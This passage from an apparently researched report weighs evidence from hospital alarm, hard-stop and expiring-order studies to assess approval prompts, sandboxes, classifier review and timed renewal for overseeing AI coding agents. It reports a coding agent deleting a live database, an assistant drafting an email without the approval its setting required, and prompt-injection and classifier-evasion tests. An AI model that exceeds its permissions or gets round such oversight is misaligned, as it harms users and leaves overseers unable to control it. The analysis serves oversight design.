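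Leaving nurses to adjust the alarm limits seems to achieve less. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* examined 337 patients with heart-rate alarms, apparently from the same month of recordings that Drew and colleagues used. Staff adjusted the limits for only 51% of them, typically after almost 18 hours. The median change to the upper limit was 5 beats per minute, and the alarms did not become measurably less frequent.

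Acceptance rates can also mislead. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the number of drug alerts and the share doctors accepted in the five months before and after a hospital raised its severity threshold. Suppose doctors accept 5% of 80 intermediate alerts and 20% of 20 severe ones, or 8% overall. Removing the intermediate alerts would raise the overall rate to 20% even if doctors treated severe alerts as before. A trial should therefore compare responses to the same kind of alert before and after the change.

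### Confining coding agents

A *sandbox* restricts which files a program can change and which network connections it can make. Since the computer enforces these limits, an agent needs to ask for approval only when it has to go beyond them. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

Removing harmless requests should make the remaining prompts more worth reading. In the earlier example, 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, and reading each request saved an average of 5.76 seconds. If sandboxing removed 840 harmless requests from that thousand, 1 of the remaining 160 would be harmful, and reading each one would save an average of 36 seconds, enough to justify a 15-second read. Rational neglect therefore predicts that people would read more carefully, and the low-prevalence effect predicts that they would catch a larger share of harmful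 requests.

Anthropic's 84% figure measures the number of prompts, not how well people answer them, so it doesn't test either prediction. In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not make people stricter. But a sandbox can block a command from reaching files outside its limits even if nobody is paying attention.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to an overly broad sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work. They also point out that users widen an agent's permissions whenever they click "always allow", while nothing systematically narrows them again. Even when a sandbox's boundary is drawn correctly, an agent can destroy valuable files inside it.

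### Ranking alerts by severity

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, used hospital records to compare alerts that looked and behaved differently depending on severity with alerts that did not. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity and 34% at the hospital that did not.

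A rate of exactly 100% is suspicious, because attentive doctors would occasionally have a good reason to disagree. The top rank was probably a hard stop that left clinicians no way to order both drugs. If so, the result shows that software can enforce a rule, but it isn't evidence that ranking made anyone read more carefully. The hospitals were also not randomly assigned to the two designs, so their staff and patients may have differed.

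Evidence from outside hospitals is less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. Clinicians who had used the system longer accepted somewhat more alerts, though habituation would be expected to make them accept fewer. Those who wrote more prescriptions did accept fewer.

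Ranking AI agents' requests could reserve a distinctive prompt for the rare, serious ones, as the "fog of warnings" experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during a task, but none adapted its screening to risk in the way researchers had proposed. Claude Code has since made automated review its default, which reduces the number of prompts but doesn't rank those that remain. Ranking could also make people more likely to approve a dangerous request if the software labels it routine.

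### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks an action completely. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a slightly weaker version on orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, their "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs.

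The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual intervention by a pharmacist. Clinicians who got the near-hard stop did not reorder the drug for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the pharmacist group.

The university's review board at first rejected the study because it thought the new alert would obviously work, so it would be unethical to give some patients only the usual intervention. After six months, the board stopped the trial because the new alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

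The trial's main measure would count it as a success if a doctor gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed, just as it would if the doctor avoided a dangerous combination. Four delays are few beside 111 desired responses, but the response rate alone would not have shown them.

Another hard stop shows how an intervention can distort its own outcome measure. *Changing the culture of urine culturing* (Suleyman, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a block on laboratory tests of urine from patients with catheters. The medical director of infection prevention had to review the case and approve any override. AONL's *EMR ‘hard stop’ reduces CAUTI rates* reports that catheter-related infections fell by 86%. But hospitals use these tests to identify such infections, so fewer tests would mean fewer recorded infections even if just as many patients were ill. Some recorded infections may also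 have been false positives, since catheters often pick up harmless bacteria.

A second person's approval is a stronger check than another click, provided that person reviews the case independently. This is practical for a few exceptional orders, but a director who had to approve hundreds a day could end up rubber-stamping them.

### Catheters that come out by default

Hospitals also use *automatic stop orders*, which end a treatment unless somebody renews it or the patient still meets set conditions. These are the closest tested equivalent to a renewal with a fail-closed default.

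Staff often leave urinary catheters in place after patients stop needing them. Three hospitals in Ontario randomly assigned 692 patients to usual care or to a standing order to remove the catheter once no listed reason for keeping it applied. Patients with the standing order spent 1.69 fewer days with a catheter they didn't need. Staff had to put a catheter back in 8.6% of these patients and 7.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

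The trial is good evidence that changing the default can reduce unnecessary catheter use. It doesn't show that doctors became more attentive, because staff could follow the list without asking a doctor to reconsider. That may be an advantage, since the improvement doesn't depend on a tired doctor reconsidering each catheter.

Urinary infections were about as common with the standing order (19.0%) as without it (20.2%). *Putting catheters on a clock* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) reports a review in which reminders or stop orders prevented 52% of catheter-related infections. The Ontario results don't support an effect that large, since they are compatible with anything from a 34% fall in infections to a 33% rise.

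*Reducing indwelling urinary catheter use through staged introduction of electronic clinical decision support* (Youngerman, Salmasian and colleagues, 2018) followed a hospital system as it introduced training, tracking, reminders and finally orders that expired. Days of catheter use fell by 28% between the first and last phases, and staff reinserted catheters slightly less often. The drop can't be attributed to expiry alone, because the last phase also required doctors to consider alternatives and give a reason for each catheter.

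A much larger completed trial, Columbia University's *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, had 79,369 patients and should separate these effects better. In half the design, catheter orders expired after 48 hours unless somebody acted, and staff got an alert about the expiry. In the other half, orders had no time limit. Columbia does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026.

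### Antibiotics that stop too soon

Stopping an antibiotic by default is riskier, because a patient with a serious infection may need it for longer. At one hospital, Cleary and Nolan found six cases in a year in which treatment lapsed because nobody reordered the drug. The patients missed two to seven days of treatment, and the lapses may have contributed to one death (Engels, Evans and McKenna, 2004, *Effect on Duration of Antimicrobial Therapy*). In five of the six cases, the hospital had failed to attach the expiry notice to the doctor's orders, so the doctors may have been willing to renew but unaware that they needed to.

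Engels and colleagues compared three periods at their hospital. With a seven-day stop, 11.8% of antibiotic courses lasted more than eight days. A year after the hospital removed the stop, this had risen to 17.2%. The hospital then introduced a five-day stop, expecting shorter courses, but 15.6% still lasted more than eight days.

Asking for renewal more often did not produce better control, possibly because the five-day stop came before doctors felt ready to decide. Notices went out a day or two before expiry, and Engels and colleagues suspect that some doctors ordered longer courses to avoid another reminder so soon, much as a programmer clicks "don't ask again". The shorter interval is only one possible explanation, because the hospital was also short of pharmacists and the researchers did not check whether the patients in each period were equally ill.

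More recent results vary:

- Oliver, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment*, found that median treatment fell from 6.2 to 5 days, with no safety concerns. The hospital exempted many serious infections.
- ContagionLive reports a study of pneumonia patients in which default stop dates and a required reason for treatment made almost no difference. The median was 4.4 days before the change and 4.5 after it.
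- Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*, followed a 72-hour stop for two powerful antibiotics. The share of courses lasting longer than that fell from 44% to 38% at first, but the reduction did not last over the following six years.

The fading effect in the last study looks like habituation, but doctors who kept renewing may have been making the right decision, since about nine in ten of the long courses the hospital assessed were appropriate. The hospital also changed its electronic records system in 2018, which could have affected the comparison.

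### What doctors do when an order expires

*"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) gives unusually direct evidence about individual renewals. Of 100 patients with lung infections at two Australian hospitals, 34 had an antibiotic order reach the automatic stop. Doctors continued the drug for 10 of them, deliberately ended treatment for 12, and switched 10 from a drip to oral medicine. The other two missed treatment by mistake, one for 24 hours and the other for 48, without recorded harm. Reduced weekend staffing and a computer outage contributed.

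Doctors changed or ended treatment in 22 of 34 cases, which is hard to reconcile with widespread rubber-stamping. But the default interval was five days, and many patients are due for a change by then anyway. The study didn't follow doctors through repeated renewals. Galimam and colleagues worry about "antibiotic hardstop fatigue", in which doctors reorder by habit, and Public Health Ontario's *Antimicrobial Stewardship Strategy* warns that a doctor who doesn't know the patient may do the same. Neither source measured how often this happens.

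A second person can catch accidental lapses. *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues, 2020) describes three Pennsylvania hospitals where pharmacists reviewed every expired antibiotic order. Over 13 months, the pharmacists contacted doctors 401 times about lapses that looked accidental, and the doctors reordered the drug 295 times. For the most dangerous infections, such as sepsis, they reordered it in 52 of 59 cases. The contacts took pharmacists an estimated 33 to 67 hours in total.

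Missed doses of one preventive antibiotic fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. The pharmacists' calls may not have been the only cause, because the hospitals also tried to make renewals less frequent by encouraging doctors to use 90-day orders for drugs that patients needed long term.

Letting a treatment order expire without warning can be safe if most patients no longer need the treatment. *Stop in Time* reviews a study of newborns whose antibiotics stopped unless a doctor wrote a new order, and doctors were not warned before the old one expired. Adverse events did not increase, but the infection they were guarding against was uncommon. The same design would be dangerous for patients with confirmed sepsis.

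### Planting test items among real work

Airport baggage scanners can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, a method called *threat image projection*. The screener then learns that it was a test, whether or not they reported the weapon. Supervisors can therefore measure the catch rate during ordinary work, which they couldn't do from approval logs alone.

Real weapons are so rare that it is harder to establish whether the tests improve detection of them. The best support comes from Wolfe's laboratory experiments, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also false alarms. Test images shown only occasionally during a shift may have a smaller effect.

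The method could work for AI agents, since Anthropic's planted-command trial has shown how to display a dangerous command without running it. Suppose a programmer answers 100 requests a day, of which 1 in 50 is a test and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The programmer would see two tests a day and a real danger about once every ten days. If the programmer caught 16 of the 20 tests in those ten days, the measured catch rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A company could assess a team much sooner than it could assess one person.

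Tests can also make reading prompts worthwhile for a programmer who would lose nothing from real harm. If reading a prompt takes 15 seconds and catches 80% of the tests, it is worth the time once missing a test means losing about 16 minutes, perhaps to compulsory retraining.

About 95% of the harmful requests this programmer saw would be tests. The programmer might learn to recognise the tests by their style and still miss real dangers, or might mistake a real danger for a test. Tests therefore have to fit the current task and resemble the mistakes agents actually make. They take work to write, and if a test were too ambiguous, people would be marked wrong for reasonable decisions. More tests would also interrupt people more, and might make them refuse too many safe requests.

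### Number matching

An attacker who has stolen a password may still need its owner to approve the sign-in on a phone. Some attackers send request after request until the owner taps "approve" by mistake or to make them stop. *Number matching* prevents blind approvals by requiring the owner to enter a number on the phone that matches the one on the sign-in screen. When an attacker is signing in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the owner doesn't know what to enter. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for sign-in notifications in its Authenticator app in 2023.

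Number matching works because the owner can see the number for a genuine sign-in but not for an attacker's. A correct answer is good evidence that the person approving can see the right screen, but not that they have judged whether the sign-in is wise. An attacker can still defeat the method by phoning the owner and persuading them to enter the number.

An AI agent's safe and harmful requests usually appear on the same screen, so a programmer could copy a number from either without reading the command. A better prompt would ask for something the programmer could find only by reading the request, such as which database a command will delete. Even a programmer who understands the request may decide badly, as the fake installation experiment showed.

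| Remedy | Evidence | Effect on attention | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hospital alarms | 89% fewer audible alarms on a Boston ward; no improvement in alarm fatigue in the pilot by Sowan and colleagues | Seldom measured directly | Staff miss a problem that no longer triggers an alarm |
| Sandboxing | 84% fewer prompts in Anthropic's internal use | Not measured | The boundary is too broad, or the agent does damage inside it |
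| Ranked alerts | Acceptance of the most severe alerts was 100% with ranking and 34% without, in a nonrandomized comparison | Unclear, because the top rank was probably a hard stop | People trust a wrong "low risk" label |
| Hard stops | 57.2% desired responses against 13.5% in a randomized trial | Not measured separately from compliance | Needed actions are delayed |
| Authorization that lapses | Fewer unnecessary catheter days in a randomized trial; mixed results for antibiotics | Doctors changed or ended treatment in 22 of 34 expiries, with no test of long repetition | Needed treatment stops, or people choose longer authorizations to avoid reminders |
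| Planted tests | Frequent targets with feedback raised detection in the laboratory | Probably positive, but unproven for agent approvals | More false alarms, and people who learn to spot the tests |
| Number matching | Its design prevents a blind approval of a remote attacker's sign-in | Shows access to the right screen, not judgment | Attackers trick people into entering the number, or users copy it without reading |

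## Arguments about renewable authorization for autonomous AI agents

An AI agent's authorization could also expire after a fixed time T unless a person renewed it, much as a train brakes unless its driver releases the pedal. Each renewal would cover everything the agent's settings allow until the next one is due, whereas a permission prompt covers one action. Researchers do not appear to have run a trial of timed renewals for AI agents, so the debate relies on arithmetic, evidence about other prompts, and argument.

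### Choosing the interval

Suppose an agent's authorization must be renewed every T hours. Its supervisor may fall ill, resign or forget about it at any point in that interval, leaving it to run unattended for up to T hours, and for T/2 hours on average. If the agent works around the clock, it also produces 24/T prompts a day. Halving the average unattended time means halving T, which doubles the number of prompts.

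The last column below assumes that one person supervises 20 agents and spends 33 seconds on each renewal, which is about the median time per decision with the best prompt design that Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Interval | Average overrun | Prompts per agent per day | Review time for 20 agents, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 288 | 132 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 96 | 44 minutes |
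| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24 | 11 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 | About 3 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1 | About half a minute |

At 15-minute intervals, the supervisor answers 80 prompts an hour and has 16 minutes left for other work. With 27 agents, answering prompts would take the whole hour. Even at 80 an hour, the supervisor would answer 50 prompts in less than 40 minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after that many.

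Even 44 minutes is probably too low, because a few long reviews can raise the average well above the median, and because Hossain and colleagues' participants judged single requests rather than a quarter of an hour of an agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the right threshold for human oversight is still unknown, especially when one person supervises many agents.

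A tap that shows only presence might take two seconds, or less than three minutes an hour for all 20 agents. The purpose of a renewal therefore affects how often it makes sense to ask for one. Suppose a company wants to minimise the combined cost of answering prompts and leaving agents unattended. Per hour, the prompts cost r/T and the unattended running costs kT/2D, and their sum is smallest when

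T = √(2rD ÷ k)

Here *r* is the time a renewal takes and *D* is the average time between a supervisor's disappearances, both in hours. Each unattended hour creates *k* hours of repair work. If a supervisor disappears once every ten days and *k* is 1, the best interval between renewals is about two hours for a 33-second review and half an hour for a two-second tap. If *k* is 100, the best interval for a 33-second review falls to about 13 minutes. The formula leaves out the harm that a careful reviewer prevents while present and the concentration lost to each interruption.

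### Renewal as a sign of life

Supporters of timed renewal can concede that most renewals will be reflexive. Someone still has to press the button, so an agent that nobody is attending will stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes time limits that make orphaned agents shut down by themselves. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes a more extreme case, in which an agent on a blockchain keeps running after its owner dies.

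This argument requires only that a person be present, so habituation does little to weaken it. A well-practised habit may even help, because the person will forget fewer renewals. But the argument fails if something other than a person can renew the authorization. At Hoxie, an automatic horn kept resetting the locomotive's alerter, and a programmer could similarly write a short script that keeps renewing an agent's authorization.

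Even if only a few supervisors automated the renewal button, agents would run unattended for much longer on average. Suppose agents need hourly renewal, their supervisors leave for a 60-hour weekend, and 5% of the supervisors have automated the button. The other 95% of agents stop after half an hour on average, but the average across all agents is about 3.5 hours, nearly all of it because the automated 5% run all weekend. Cutting the interval to five minutes would reduce the average to about 3 hours. If the extra prompts led another 1% of supervisors to automate the button, the average would rise to about 3.6 hours, slightly longer than with hourly renewal.

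*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a similar weakness in its fictional standard, which requires every agent to have a human owner. The strongest attack on that rule is a synthetic human. A renewal system meant to provide evidence of human presence therefore has to check that the response came from a person.

When an agent's authorization expires, the authorization of any agents it has put to work also has to expire, or they could carry on after it stops. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may continue to act on the assumption that consent still holds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents.

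### Approval that wears out the approver

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) believe that current forms of approval do active damage and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while getting a job done, and repeated approvals wear down their attention. They also gradually lose the skill needed to spot the agent's mistakes, because it does work they once did themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it needs help.

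Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which users will find even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence that people approve carelessly is strong, but the evidence that they lose skill is weaker. It comes mostly from other uses of automation and AI, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and does not show that approving an agent's actions makes people worse at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". A programmer who no longer writes code may lose skill whether or not the agent asks for renewals, so abolishing renewals would not preserve that skill.

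Their objection is still serious for anyone who wants renewals to reflect judgment. A company that sees a full record of approvals may believe its reviewers are careful and relax another safeguard, such as a sandbox. The reviewers may also believe they are careful, much as participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually confident in code whose hidden faults they had missed.

A presence check can avoid some of this false assurance if it records only that somebody responded and when, not that they approved the work. Developers should also keep these responses out of training data, because a person who confirms they are at their desk hasn't expressed an opinion about the agent's plan.

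Mitchell and colleagues want oversight to be better supported rather than reduced. They recommend enforced breaks, planted errors, rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. The last requirement would rule out most programmers who supervise their own coding agents. They also propose checking whether review times rise when an agent's work becomes more complex, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick answers raise suspicion can wait a minute before clicking "yes".

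### Automated review with a person in reserve

Anthropic's alternative is to have a classifier review every action and to bring in a person when the classifier keeps blocking the agent. Anthropic bases its case on the classifier's much higher catch rate. It has also added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To run one of these, users have to leave auto mode or type the command themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

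This approach requires a judgment about each action but doesn't require anyone to be present. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning. If authorization had to be renewed every hour and nobody worked a night shift, those agents would stop within an hour of the last renewal.

But a classifier that judges single actions can't detect whether anyone still wants the work. An agent might spend money for weeks on a cancelled project without taking one action that looks dangerous. Timed renewal would catch this. A company could use both methods, having a classifier review actions and asking a person once a day whether each task should continue. Answering for 20 agents, at 33 seconds each, would take 11 minutes a day.

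Companies could face considerable pressure to remove even that prompt. According to Anthropic, auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but a company that attributes even half of the gain to auto mode has a reason to avoid anything that makes agents wait.

### Who checks the automated reviewer

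After Apollo Research's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened its classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Updates can introduce new failures, so a company would need to repeat the tests after each update.

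Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the same models resisted nearly every attack without it. With the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or fewer than one in 720. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results itself, so the public still depends on the developer to disclose how well its classifier works.

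Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because text that manipulates the agent might also manipulate its reviewer. They also argue that some judgments depend on facts the user never stated. Even a highly capable model can't determine that a folder of old files contains a client's only copy of a contract unless somebody provides that information.

The circular problem is a matter of degree, since a reviewer that sees different information from the agent may resist an attack that fools the agent. The argument about missing facts is stronger, but a person who approves without reading doesn't supply those facts either. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions that an AI model had sent to them for a decision.

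Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice as evidence that human participation is indispensable. All 21 products they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions. Anthropic's change of default in August weakens that argument. People still handle escalations in auto mode, but most actions no longer require their approval.

### Permissions that shrink by default

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) mainly criticizes the choice users must make between constant prompts and automated reviewers that they can't easily see or control. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Claude's chatbot set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The user probably did want the draft, but somebody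 who chose that setting could reasonably have expected to be asked.

Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when they reopened it. Anthropic may have changed its products since then, but the tests show how a permission can remain in force after the user has forgotten granting it. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

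Expiry would narrow an agent's permissions again without anyone having to remember to do it, which would address Wang and colleagues' complaint about "always allow". It would also make the person's judgment more useful if the renewal screen listed what the agent could currently do and offered a smaller set of permissions, instead of a choice between renewing all of them or none.

Making permissions expire wouldn't remove the incentive to grant too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes users who respond to repetitive prompts by granting blanket permissions broader than they originally intended. If those permissions expired every hour, the same users would probably look for a way to make them permanent. The transparency that Michael and Roesner demand would at least let users see whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model had approved each action.

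### Calibrating expiry

An expiry time is a crude measure of whether an agent's authority is still valid. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the term *authorization decay* in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for permission that becomes stale or excessive as a task develops. An agent may finish its task after ten minutes and hold valid credentials for another fifty. Its credentials may also expire halfway through the task, so that a person has to renew them without a reminder of what they were for.

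Surapani and colleagues therefore suggest limiting an agent's authority by more than time. Authority could end when the task does, after a set number of uses, or when an event such as a change in the user's instructions makes the original permission doubtful. They would let an agent read low-risk information with narrow credentials and a log, have the receiving system check medium-risk operations, and ask a person to reapprove payments, deletions and other high-risk actions. The approval prompt should show the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent, and let the person edit the request or approve it once.

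According to a review of 89 sources, too much reauthorization leads to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while too little leaves stale authority in place. The review is not a trial, and it leaves open how to set the renewal interval T. The hospital that shortened its antibiotic stop from seven days to five didn't get better control, so a designer can't assume that a stricter setting will work better.

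### Who pays when authority lapses

Shorter intervals also cause more accidental stops. If the supervisor of 20 agents misses just 1% of renewals, 15-minute intervals will cause about six unwanted stops in an eight-hour day, while four-hour intervals will cause one every two and a half working days.

Stopping an agent sometimes causes only a few minutes' delay, but it could also leave a database half moved or a customer's order half placed. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be impractical where it would cause significant economic loss. In hospitals, patients missed treatment when their doctors' antibiotic orders lapsed. A lapsed authorization could likewise harm an agent's customers rather than the person responsible for renewing it.

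If the supervisor is blamed for every interruption but other people suffer from a harmful renewal, the supervisor has a strong incentive to renew. A company can reduce this pressure by making lapses less disruptive. For example, the agent could finish or reverse its current step, save its work and wait, but it should not be able to start anything new. Pausing safely is harder for an agent that trades shares or manages a power supply, because doing nothing can be dangerous. Such a system may need a second person on call before its authority expires, much as the Pennsylvania hospitals had pharmacists who followed up lapsed orders.

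### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the systems' overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to override the system and to stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. Article 14 does not require periodic renewals of authorization or set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

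In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. A provider could treat the awareness duty as a requirement to display a notice, but they argue that the law should demand measures that reduce the bias. Mackworth's radar experiments give some reason to agree, since urging people to pay attention did not change how their performance declined.

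The provider also has the duty to make overseers aware, while the organisation using the system, the *deployer*, decides how many prompts each employee has to answer. The deployer must assign competent people to oversight, but a notice from the provider cannot give them enough time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also links workload to judgment, warning that approval of individual decisions turns into rubber-stamping when people have to process too many.

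Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult, because it is often unclear what an unbiased person would have decided. Planted requests could help, since their right answers are known in advance. A regulator could ask a deployer how often its reviewers catch planted requests, instead of trying to prove that bias caused a particular decision.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which are mainly systems for listed uses in fields such as education and asylum, and safety components of regulated products. A design that encourages over-reliance doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, so many coding agents will probably fall outside the article.

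The requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply in early December 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Standards bodies had published only one of the supporting standards by then, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the remaining standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would give providers more specific guidance than an instruction to keep people aware of the bias.
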